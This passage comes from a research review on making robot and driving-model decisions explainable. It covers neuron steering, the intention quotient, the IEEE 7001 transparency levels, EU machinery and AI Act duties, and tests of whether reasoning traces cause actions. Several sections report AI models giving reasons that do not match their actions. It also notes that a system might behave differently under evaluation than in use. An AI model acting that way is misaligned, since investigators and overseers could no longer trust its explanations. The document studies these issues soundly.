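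Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, examined which words individual neurons favoured. Training on robot movements had rewired fewer than 25 per cent of the neurons they studied for producing actions. Many of the others still represented recognisable concepts, even though the policy now output only movements. The researchers then forced groups of neurons to stay active. In simulation, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" group than with the "slow" group. People can therefore find a concept they have a name for without retraining the network, and that concept can affect what the robot does. But "fast" describes how a robot moves, and an accident investigator would more often need to know what it was trying to achieve.

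*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines whether a robot's policy represents its task or only a path to a particular place. The policy reliably put a can of soup into a basket, but when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, it dropped the soup on the floor.

Researchers recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the same policy while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. π0.5 repeated the path from the first task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, whereas a policy with a concept of the task might have looked for the right object in the new scene. SmolVLA repeated the path in only 52.1 per cent of episodes and GR00T N1.5 in 57.0 per cent.

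On a physical arm, the researchers replayed activations after moving the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm performed the grasp at the old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there, and otherwise closed its hand on nothing.

The 99.6 per cent is less striking than it looks, because in these tests Grant and colleagues overwrote two layers near the output of the action expert. By that point the network has probably largely determined the movement, so it is not very surprising that the old one came out. Tests that left the activations unchanged support their conclusion better. They cite a benchmark that moved objects slightly, on which OpenVLA and an earlier version of π0.5 failed every LIBERO task and π0.5 itself succeeded at most 38 per cent of the time.

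If they are right, the obvious description of the robot's intention can be wrong even when the robot succeeds. Anyone watching would say it meant to put the soup in the basket. A better description might be that it meant to move its hand to a certain point and let go, and the basket happened to be there. A designer who believed the first description would not expect the robot to fail if someone moved the basket.

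The study also shows that finding information in a network does not establish how much the network relies on it. The researchers could recover the instruction from the internal representations of all five vision-language-action models, but four of the five gave it less weight than the camera image whenever the scene alone made the task clear.

In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi tested where in a network the wording of an instruction affects the predicted movement. They altered the instructions in 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO, then patched activations from the original instruction back in, layer by layer. The movements predicted by both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed greatly when the instruction was blank or its directions were reversed, with "left" changed to "right", but much less when it named an object that was not in the scene. A robot told to pick up something absent might therefore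 carry on with whatever the scene suggests, and its instruction would be a poor guide to what it was doing. The experiment measured predicted movements rather than a robot in action, and the researchers stress that it shows where language has an influence, not whether the model understands it correctly.

These tools need to be checked on each model. Wulff and Cangelosi also tried an approximation of activation patching that needs less computation, and it agreed closely with the full method on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5. Grant and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders. When they averaged π0.5's activations over 50 positions before passing them through an autoencoder, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, even though the autoencoder's reconstruction was more than 95 per cent accurate by the usual statistical measure. An account of a network's activity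 can therefore score well and still leave out what the robot needs to act, so a certifier would want to see that the account preserved the robot's behaviour before relying on it.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

An assessor may have no trace and no access to the network, or may not trust either. For judging intention, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose comparing what the robot did with what it could have done. They treat it as evidence of intention if the robot acted nearly as it would if it were trying to bring about an outcome, and had a real chance to do otherwise.

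The assessor needs a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every situation that could follow. A probabilistic model checker then calculates three chances of reaching the outcome from a given situation. P is the chance under the robot's own policy, while Pmin and Pmax are the lowest and highest chances that any policy could have produced. The intention quotient is the position of P between those bounds:

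`intention quotient = (P − Pmin) ÷ (Pmax − Pmin)`

Suppose the outcome is a collision between a driverless car and a pedestrian. Even the most careful policy would have a 0.05 chance of hitting the person, who might step out too late for any car to stop. A policy designed to hit them would have a 0.85 chance. The car's own policy has a 0.65 chance, so its quotient is (0.65 − 0.05) ÷ (0.85 − 0.05), or 0.75.

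The denominator, here 0.80, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the choice of policy mattered. If the bounds had been 0.05 and 0.10, a car with a chance of 0.0875 would also have scored 0.75, but almost nothing it did could have changed the result. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore judge a whole sequence of events by averaging the quotients, giving more weight to moments with more scope.

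| Moment | Pmin | Pmax | P | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Car is almost at the crossing | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The weighted average is (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25) ÷ (0.80 + 0.20), or 0.65, and the average scope is 0.50. In their case study, the researchers drew conclusions only when the scope was at least 0.5. They took a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intention and 0.25 or less as evidence against it, so this car's behaviour would be inconclusive.

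In their case study, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The car scored 0.73, but with a scope of only 0.18, because by then it could do little. The method therefore generates similar scenarios and tests the same policy in them. The researchers varied the ice, removed the truck and made the pedestrian more or less cautious. They compared three policies in this way.

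| Policy | Scenarios examined | Quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence that it aimed to hit the pedestrian |
| Second | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Inconclusive |
| Third | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence that it did not |

The results are impressive because the policies were hard to tell apart in the original accident. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no access to the robot's beliefs, but the extra scenarios also help with this weakness. A rescue robot that missed the survivor and one that prioritized its battery would both score highly for leaving a person behind, but a scenario with the person in plain view would separate them.

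*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) explains that a robot pursuing an outcome may still have a quotient below 1. This can happen because its training stopped too early, because it is balancing that outcome against other goals, or because it learned in a world slightly different from the real one. The thesis calls a robot committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is possible and not yet certain. A robot that gives up on an outcome once it becomes impossible can therefore still count as committed.

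The opposite error seems more worrying. A car built only to arrive quickly might speed over the crossing much as a car trying to hit someone would. It could get a high quotient for collisions without having any goal that involves pedestrians. "Reckless" would describe it better than "intentional", but the quotient alone does not distinguish the two.

The assessor's choices also affect the result. In the case study, the researchers left out policies that stopped the car when no pedestrian was within 15 metres, because comparing a car with one that hardly moves would be unfair. That is reasonable, but a different rule could change the bounds and therefore the quotient. The method also needs an accurate model of everything that mattered in the accident. For a neural network, someone must first work out what the network would do in each modelled situation, and the simulated crossing had about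 120,000 states.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more generally that no measure based on observers' judgements of goals can be objective, because whether an observer sees a goal in some behaviour depends on the context and the observer's purposes. On this view, a score for goal-directedness is just one more observation about the system. The objection is weaker against the intention quotient than against an informal impression, because two assessors who use the same model, outcome and permitted policies will calculate the same number, though they may disagree about which to use. An investigator could reasonably treat a high quotient as a reason to look further, but would need other evidence to conclude that the robot had the goal.

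A regulator might want to know, more broadly, how far a system behaves like an intentional actor. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes the Functional Intentionality Test for AI systems in general. Evaluators watch a system plan, use tools and deal with interruptions, then score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | What evaluators look for |
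|---|---|
| Purpose | Behaviour organised around a stable objective |
| Foresight | Anticipating later consequences |
| Volition | Starting actions that nobody asked for |
| Temporal commitment | Keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions |
| Coherence | Steps and explanations that fit together |

The average of the scores determines a level, from 0 for an average below 1 to 4 for an average of at least 3.6. Higher levels call for closer supervision. The paper's example is a hypothetical program that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer. Its estimated score is about 3.0, which puts it at level 3, and the paper suggests that the lawyer should have to approve important clauses. Designers could also lower the level, for instance by limiting the program's memory so that it cannot pursue a plan for as long.

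The average can hide a dangerous combination of scores. A system that scored 4 on everything except foresight, where it scored 0, would average 3.2. That would put it at the same level as the contract program, even though it would persist with its plans regardless of the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores and restricting a system with high commitment and volition but little foresight.

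The test measures how much intentional structure a system has, but would not identify which goal made a rescue robot leave. Chiappetta and Mahari only propose the test and leave its validation to future work, including checking whether different evaluators would give the same system the same score. They also warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use.

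## Requiring transparency by standard and by law

A robot can tell a firefighter why it left a building, or give an investigator a record of what it believed, only if its maker built in those features. A maker may add neither unless a customer or a law requires it. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield proposed that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. He called the idea radical, and thought it should be illegal to operate such a system without something like an aircraft's flight recorder.

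Winfield later helped to write the IEEE's transparency standard. He and his colleagues argue that robots are transparent only if designers make them so. They cite a survey that found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, more than any other principle. But each set has its own vague definition, so a company could endorse all 73 without changing its robots. The group therefore tried to define transparency as a set of features that a robot either has or lacks, so that a buyer or regulator could ask for a feature and check that the robot has it.

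### Levels from 0 to 5

The IEEE published its transparency standard, IEEE 7001, on March 4, 2022, and it is free to read, according to the AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It applies to robots and to software such as chatbots and loan-approval systems. The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5, for the most that a system could achieve.

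Each level above 0 describes a feature, and an assessor decides only whether the robot demonstrably has it. The working group considered basing the levels on what good robots already offered, but chose to push designers further. Level 1 is a feature that a well-designed robot would already have or that its designers could easily add. The higher levels are harder to meet, and some depended on research that was still under way.

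| Level | What a robot must offer its users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that sets out how it will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual, such as a simulation |
| 3 | A way to ask "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A way to ask "what would you do if …?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

Levels 0 to 4 follow the descriptions for robots that Winfield and colleagues gave in 2021, when the standard was still a draft and they listed level 5 as undefined. The definition of level 5 comes from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), which used a slightly later draft and found no significant difference between that draft's levels for users and the published ones. The published wording is more general because it must also cover software. For example, level 4 requires a brief explanation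 of what the system does "in a given situation".

A designer can skip levels on this scale, for example by offering a simulation instead of a manual. Ranking "what would you do if …?" above "why?" seems right for a household robot, because people surveyed by Wachowiak and colleagues cared more about how a robot would handle difficult situations than about why it had done something.

The scale for investigators is cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also have everything in levels 1 to 3. The right-hand column below shows what each level would add in an imagined case where a rescue robot drove out and left a survivor upstairs.

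| Level | What the robot must have | What an investigator would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the scene around it for playback | Video of the stairs and the rubble |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and outputs to the motors | A patch of heat upstairs, the battery at 12 per cent, the wheels starting to turn |
| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | The decision "return to base", with the time |
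| 4 | A log that includes the reasons for those decisions | "Person upstairs; battery low; battery ranks first" |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log | A timeline that lines up the video, readings and reasons |

At level 3, the investigator would know that the sensors had detected heat and that the robot had decided to leave, but not whether its software had interpreted the heat as coming from a person. Only the level 4 log shows this directly.

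### Recording reasons as well as events

Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka call a recorder for robots an "ethical black box", after the flight recorder. IEEE 7001 requires an event data recorder for investigators but describes what the recorder must do only in general terms. Winfield and colleagues expected a level 2 log to be easy to build, though many robots did not have one. Level 3 was harder because robots' logs had no standard format. Carmakers had one, SAE J1698, and the IEEE was developing another.

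Level 4 is the only level that an engineer can't achieve by attaching a separate recorder to a finished robot. Such a recorder can tap the cameras and motor signals, but the reasons for the robot's actions are inside its control program, and the robot's interface to other software doesn't normally expose them, so the control program itself has to send them to the recorder.

Some of the robots described earlier could do this with little change. R5's planner already sends its active drive to a server. A BDI agent could log each plan it selects and the beliefs that made the plan available. Koeman and colleagues' "why did you do that?" button uses such a log.

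A vision-language-action model has no plan or belief to send to the recorder. If it writes a reasoning trace, the recorder could store that, although the trace may not have produced the movement. A designer could also store the camera images and an exact copy of the network for investigators to probe afterwards. Investigators would still have to find the reason in that evidence, and level 4 as written seems to require the reason to be in the log already.

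### Specifying a hospital vacuum cleaner

To show how a company might use the standard, Winfield and colleagues invent one called nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell them to hospitals, clinics and care homes. Its staff visit these places and talk to cleaners and managers. Before designing the robot, they write down which levels of transparency it must reach for each group.

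| Group | Level | What nextVac will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 and 2 | An obviously mechanical design, lights and sounds that indicate what the robot is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, a description of the robot and its validation, and a simulation of it |
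| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and full records of all three |

The company also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides that users don't need to ask the robot questions, because the robot does only a few things and its lights and sounds show which one it is doing. The company leaves the reasons for decisions out of the log because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

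The second justification is better than it may look. Suppose the cleaner stops across a ward doorway just as staff are rushing a patient through. Its log would show that it decided to stop, but not whether it had detected a person, lost its way or run low on power. But the log also contains the sensor readings, and a robot that follows fixed rules should make the same decision again when given the same readings. An investigator could look for the reason by replaying those readings in the simulation that nextVac built for certifiers, provided the simulation is accurate enough. If the robot had kept learning after the incident, this would work only if the maker had saved a copy of its software from that day.

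However, nextVac's promise that the log will contain no personal data conflicts with level 3, which includes level 1's requirement to record the scene around the robot. In a hospital, that scene includes patients. The company could blur faces or record only the distances to objects, but an investigator might then not be able to tell whether something the robot classed as a laundry bag was really a person on the floor.

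Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with privacy. Their other invented product, a talking robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes, might reveal personal information about the child who owns it when explaining itself. They also see a conflict with security, because secrecy about how a system works is often its first line of defence. To decide how much transparency each group should get, they recommend an ethical risk assessment, which examines how a robot could harm people, including by deceiving them or invading their privacy. That seems better than giving everyone the same access. An investigator could receive the full log under rules of confidentiality, while a visitor to the child's home would learn only that the bear was a robot.

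### How much the standard demands

A robot complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a rescue robot that came with a user manual and recorded nothing would comply. Winfield and colleagues say that just calling a system "compliant" would be misleading, and that its maker should list the level it reached for each group. They expect dangerous robots to need higher levels than harmless ones. The standard makes companies' choices easier to compare, but it doesn't prevent poor choices because it sets no minimum level for any type of robot.

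The group also admits that the upper levels went beyond what engineers could readily do in 2021. Answering "why" and "what if" questions was still a research topic, as were stricter forms of verification for systems that learn. Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing learning systems is still worthwhile because it can reveal where they are not transparent.

Since then, level 3 has become easier to meet, perhaps too easy. A maker could connect a robot to a language model that answers every "why?" with a fluent, made-up reason. The standard rules this out in principle, because it counts only honest information as transparency, but an assessor who checked only for a "why" function would pass the robot. Telling honest answers from invented ones requires a different kind of test than a yes-or-no list of features.

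Even the lower levels may be hard to judge with a yes or no. A software engineer interviewed by Schor and colleagues said it was impossible to tell whether a product had met level 1 for users, which calls for accessible information about how the system works. The definition did not specify who the users were, what they needed to know or how they would best understand it. Another interviewee, shown level 3, asked how detailed the explanation should be.

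Schor and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether designers would use the standard. In late 2021, they surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage autonomous systems, and interviewed 22 of them. Most respondents thought transparency for users was important, but only ten said they were likely to provide a level 3 explanation, and 24 named lack of time as an obstacle. Eighteen of the interviewees used no standards when designing the parts of a system that users see. Ten interviewees did not seem to know what an official standard was or confused standards with data-protection law.

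The researchers then showed each interviewee one of levels 1 to 3 and one of two scenarios from the standard, about moderating online videos and scoring loan applicants. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One objected that an explanation of a refused loan is frustrating unless the applicant also learns what to do next.

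These results are discouraging, but they predate the standard's publication, and most interviewees worked on software rather than robots. They also concern only the levels for users. A robot maker's safety engineers might be more familiar with standards and find a requirement to log decisions much clearer than one to provide "accessible information".

A hospital could write IEEE 7001 levels into a contract. The IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, that covers transparency (IEEE SA). But a company whose customers don't ask for the standard can ignore it. Winfield originally proposed a legal duty, and some laws now partly impose one.

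### The European Union's rules for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, will require some makers to have their robots give reasons. It applies from January 20, 2027. As of December 2026, makers still work under the directive it replaces. Machines that go on the market before the regulation applies can stay on sale under the old rules.

Annex III, which lists health and safety requirements, includes a passage on machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

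The duty is narrower than that phrase suggests. It appears among the ergonomic principles that makers must take into account when reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It covers what the machine is about to do, so it doesn't require the machine to explain what it has just done. It also protects only operators, meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The firefighter at the door would count as an operator if they were running the robot, but a passer-by who met it in a corridor would not.

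When the state of the art makes one of its objectives impossible to meet, the regulation requires makers only to come as close as possible. A company whose robot runs on a neural network might argue that nobody yet knows how to get a trustworthy explanation of the robot's actions from it. An authority could reply that the company should have chosen a more readable design, but the text doesn't settle who would be right.

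It is also unclear which robots the rule covers. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, notes that the regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour" and that the term covers much more than many engineers might assume. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only machines that keep learning in use. The European Union's own introduction to the regulation gives this reading some support, because it describes new machines that can learn to perform new actions and become more autonomous. On a broad reading, the rule also covers a robot that learned its behaviour in the factory and has not changed since. Most robots controlled by vision-language-action models would probably be covered only on the broad reading.

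Neither reading seems to cover a robot that follows plans written by hand, such as a BDI agent. The duty to explain would then apply to the robots whose behaviour is hardest to explain, and exempt those that could easily meet it. This makes some sense, because an engineer can already read a handwritten plan. But an operator standing beside the robot can't, and needs to know what it will do next however it was built.

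Annex III also requires the control systems of self-evolving machines to allow the recording of data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software-based safety systems. The maker must ensure that the machine keeps these data for a year. The wording covers how the system reached a decision, not only a list of events, but it doesn't specify what the record must contain. One maker might log the beliefs and rules behind each emergency stop, and another only the sensor reading and the stop. The first log would contain the reasons IEEE 7001 requires for level 4, while the second might reach only level 2 or 3.

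This recording duty covers only decisions made by safety systems. If Benjumea and colleagues' robot for nuclear stores counted as self-evolving, its maker would have to record how the guard agent decided to stop, but probably not how the navigation software chose the route.

The regulation also allows the data to be used "exclusively" to show that the machine meets the requirements of Annex III, and only after a national authority makes a reasoned request. The provision therefore gives an injured worker's lawyer no access, though a court might obtain the data under other laws. This limit protects privacy and trade secrets, but it excludes some of the people Winfield and colleagues wanted the records to serve.

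The control systems of all machines, whether or not they learn, must also log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep that log for five years. The log records events, but it could help explain a failure. For instance, the authority could see whether a robot began stopping in doorways straight after an update.

The regulation excludes cars, aircraft, weapons, machines built specially for the military or police, and most household appliances for domestic use. It would cover nextVac's hospital cleaner but probably not the company's home models. It would also cover a rescue robot built for a fire service, unless its maker had designed it specially for military or police use.

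### The AI Act

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, contains two relevant sets of transparency duties. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), authorities began enforcing the Act and its new transparency rules on August 2, 2026. Among other things, these rules require companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty resembles level 1 for the general public in IEEE 7001, under which a robot identifies itself as a machine. The duty does not require the system to explain its actions.

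The second set applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. They must record events automatically while they operate, and they must be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. The transparency duty comes closer than the logging duty to requiring reasons, but a maker might satisfy it with good instructions about what an output means and how far to trust it, without explaining each decision.

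These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

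These duties will not apply directly to most other robots. The same amendment took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules so that makers would not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. Cars and aircraft already had similar treatment. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by August 2, 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

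A maker that puts a learning factory robot on the market in mid-2027 will therefore have to consider how the robot tells operators what it is about to do and why, and record data on its safety decisions. The AI Act's broader requirements for logs and interpretable output may not apply to that maker for another year. The Commission could use the time to specify what a record of a decision must contain, which is the biggest uncertainty in the present text.

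### Recorders in automated cars

Because the Machinery Regulation excludes cars, their recorders come under separate rules. United Nations Regulation No. 157, first adopted in 2020, covers cars that can drive themselves within a motorway lane. It requires a log of when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. Some entries must include a reason, such as a component failure that led the system to prompt the driver to take over. These reasons explain changes in who is driving, but the regulation does not require the car to record why it overtook, braked or carried on.

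In the United States, a federal rule specifies what a crash recorder must store if a carmaker fits one, but does not require carmakers to fit them. The specified data, such as speed and braking in the seconds before an impact, also describe events. IEEE SA adds that companies often shared data from driverless cars' recorders with investigators voluntarily, so investigators depended on the companies' cooperation.

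An event log is also less useful if its list of events leaves out important ones. If a car that met the UN rule drove past a stopped school bus, as Waymo's cars did in Texas, the required log might have no entry for that moment, because the system would have stayed on, nobody would have taken over, and there would have been no emergency manoeuvre or collision. The maker might well keep much fuller records for its own engineers, but the rule would not require them.

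## Whether the reported reason is what caused the action

A rescue robot might leave a building and report "battery low, returning to base". Its battery might really be low, even though it left for another reason. An investigator who accepted that explanation would repair the wrong part.

The reported reason is unlikely to differ from the actual cause in a BDI agent or a reactive planner such as R5's, because the report comes from the same structure that selected the action. A second program can misread that structure, for instance by reporting the order of plans in a file as a preference, but an engineer can catch such an error by reading the program.

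The reason a neural network gives for an action can differ from what caused it. DeepThinkVLA, for example, computes its movements from the camera image and the instruction as well as its text, so the text and the movements could both be sensible even if the text had no effect on the movements. *ARC* (2026), which proposes a new format for robots' reasoning traces, warns that a model can satisfy its language training while still predicting actions from vision. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls it an open question whether driving models' stated rationales reflect causal reasoning or just fluent description.

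### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a robot's reasoning is functional, meaning that it improves performance, from whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action.

When a policy succeeds more often after learning to write traces, as the one built by Zawalski and colleagues did, the higher success rate does not establish that the traces explain its actions. Learning to describe pedestrians might make a network better at detecting them, which could improve its driving even if the descriptions had no effect on its actions. A trace can also be faithful, meaning that it reports what caused the action, and still lead to harm. If a car writes "the lane is clear" in front of a fallen tree and drives on because of those words, its text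 correctly explains the crash.

Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone changes the text. Their driving policy writes three steps between the camera image and the planned path: a description of the scene, a justification, and a declared manoeuvre such as "yield, keep lane". If someone replaces step k with a different step z′, a faithful policy satisfies

`P(action | step k replaced by z′) = average of P(action | last step), over the later steps that z′ leads to`

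The left side is the probability that the car takes some action after the replacement. The right side is the probability of that action if the new step could influence the car only through the steps that follow it, and nothing else had any influence. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

No usable car could meet this standard if it were taken literally. The words "turn right" don't give the position of the kerb, so the car has to look at the image again to steer, as Foutter and colleagues' own policy does. A more practical standard would let the car use the image to work out how to turn, but not to decide whether to turn.

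### Five links that should hold together

The researchers considered the replacement test impractical to use directly in training, so they used a weaker requirement, that the items within each of five pairs in the chain from image to path should be consistent with each other.

| Link | What should hold if a tree has fallen across the lane |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The camera image really shows a tree in the lane |
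| Scene description and justification | "This lane is blocked and the next one is clear" follows from the description |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The car declares a lane change |
| Manoeuvre and path | The planned path moves into the next lane |
| Justification and path | The planned path goes round the tree |

A trace passes only if all five links hold, but a policy can pass without being faithful. Suppose a car approaches a red light behind a braking lorry, its driving policy outputs "the light is red, so stop", and the car stops. Every link holds, but the network may have learned to brake whenever the vehicle ahead brakes, and to produce the sentence about the light without using it to decide. Repeating the scene without the lorry could reveal this, whereas comparing the text with the car's path could not. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call the check necessary but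 not sufficient.

Even calling the check necessary for faithfulness seems too strong. Comparing the image with the description tests whether the text is accurate, not whether it caused the action. The car that overlooked the tree and drove on because of the words "the lane is clear" would fail the check, although its text did cause the action. The proof that faithful policies pass assumes that each step makes sense given the one before. An investigator can't assume that, because they may be looking for a false belief that led to a crash.

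### What training for consistency achieved

To see whether better driving goes with better reasoning, the researchers compared versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving model, from before and after its training by trial and error. A human annotator examined the text both versions produced for 200 driving scenes. The later version's path improved most reliably where its text had also improved, but it was often more accurate even where the text was as poor as before, or worse. This is a good reason not to treat accurate driving as a sign of sound explanations, but it doesn't show whether the text influenced the path in any given scene.

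The researchers then trained a critic called Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that checks the five links. They rewarded a driving policy both for meeting the critic's criteria and for planning an accurate path. They trained the policy on scenes from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. When they rewarded accuracy alone, 43.4 per cent of the traces passed all five links, compared with 61.4 per cent when they added the critic. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. A rival method, which rewarded text for resembling an expert's reasoning, reached 57.5 per cent, so most of the gain may come from rewarding the text at all.

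After the policy was trained with a critic, the share of its paths that matched their justifications rose from 59.1 to 71.1 per cent, so an assessor could reasonably treat its text as a better forecast of its path than before. The rise is not evidence that the text had come to cause the path, because a network can get the critic's reward either by letting the text guide the path or by writing text that suits a path it would have chosen anyway.

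Foutter and colleagues also changed the scene. They used Google's Gemini model to add a hazard to each of 66 images of German roads, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The critic-trained policy did best, but its text and path both responded properly in only 7.6 per cent of the scenes. Another policy, trained only for accuracy, wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but then steered without slowing.

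The best policy scored 7.6 per cent, or five of the 66 scenes, and the other policies got about three, so it won by only about two scenes. The separate scores for path and text are more informative. The best policy's path responded properly in 21 scenes but its text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car changed its path for a hazard that its text had not properly described. Unless those changes were luck, the hazard must have affected the path by some route other than the text. None of the policies had been trained on AI-generated images, which may partly explain the low scores.

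Apart from the comparison of 200 scenes, an AI judge, Gemini, did most of the scoring. It labelled the examples that trained the critic, scored the resulting traces, and judged the responses to the hazards it had painted. Four people checked 100 traces, and Gemini agreed with their majority in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the link. That is respectable for a task on which people often disagreed. But the critic learned from Gemini's judgements, so any quirk in them would also have raised the critic-trained policy's score, and human judges might find a smaller gain than 18 points.

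### Text that matches the action without causing it

Zawalski and colleagues found that their robot's traces often correlated strongly with what it did. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how little such a correlation can mean. It measured how often the text of each of two driving models agreed with the model's driving, then replaced the text and checked whether the driving changed.

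Xiaomi's ORION seemed the more faithful of the two models. Its text matched its speed changes in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell as low as 13 per cent as it approached a stopped car, partly because it slowed early and still produced instructions to slow down when it was already crawling.

The replacements gave the opposite result. The researchers inserted a text that ORION had written while braking at every step of a drive along an empty road.

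| Text inserted into ORION | Steps at which it shortened the planned path | Average change over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The text from a moment of braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text influenced its driving, but not through its meaning. When the researchers wrote their own instructions for it to brake or accelerate, only the instruction to accelerate made it brake more than usual. The same camera image probably caused ORION both to brake and to write about braking.

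Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant. On an empty road, text about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it slow down, and text about accelerating lengthened its planned path. After 5.9 seconds with the text about a stopped car, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual. As a control, the researchers removed each model's text and used their editing tool to put the same text back. The planned path did not change, so the tool itself was not causing the effect.

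The size of the effect in Alpamayo is less certain than its direction. The model was trained on recordings of real roads but tested in a simulator, and the unfamiliar images may have made it rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their figures as upper limits. ORION was trained in the same simulator, so its result does not have this weakness. Replacing Alpamayo's text made no difference when a real obstacle was obvious, such as a stopped car filling the lane.

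An earlier version of Alpamayo responded three to five times more weakly. The researchers credit the later version's extra training, which rewarded it for matching its actions to its text. That explanation is plausible and, if right, encouraging, because it would mean designers can make a model's text influence its actions. However, the later version also had more data and a stronger underlying model, so the comparison can't show whether the extra training caused the difference.

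A designer may not want a robot's text to affect its actions too much, because mistakes in the text can then cause mistakes in the actions. Mistakes in ORION's text affect its driving less, but the text is a poor explanation of that driving.

### Replacing the text in robot arms

Trinh and colleagues tested whether correct text could make up for a wrong instruction to DeepThinkVLA. They used ten simulated tasks set at the same table, with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl, a wine bottle and other objects. Every task is possible in this scene, so the camera image can't show which one the robot should do.

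The researchers changed the object in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". In some attempts, the policy wrote its own text from this wrong instruction. In others, the researchers replaced that text with what the policy writes when given the right instruction and the same camera image, so the movements depended on the image, the wrong instruction and the right text.

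In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced the text of the same policy but left its instruction correct. They used a version of the tasks with altered lighting, textures and surrounding objects.

| Experiment | Instruction | Text before the movements | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | Right | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues | Wrong | The policy's own | 11.5% |
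| Trinh and colleagues | Wrong | Text for the right instruction | 59.3% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Right | The policy's own | 86% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Right | Corrected to match the scene | 89% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Right | Gibberish | 90% |
| Karnik and colleagues | Right | None | 91% |

In the experiment with wrong instructions, inserting the correct text recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success. All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. Only the inserted text named the right goal, so this is strong evidence that the text's content can cause this robot's actions.

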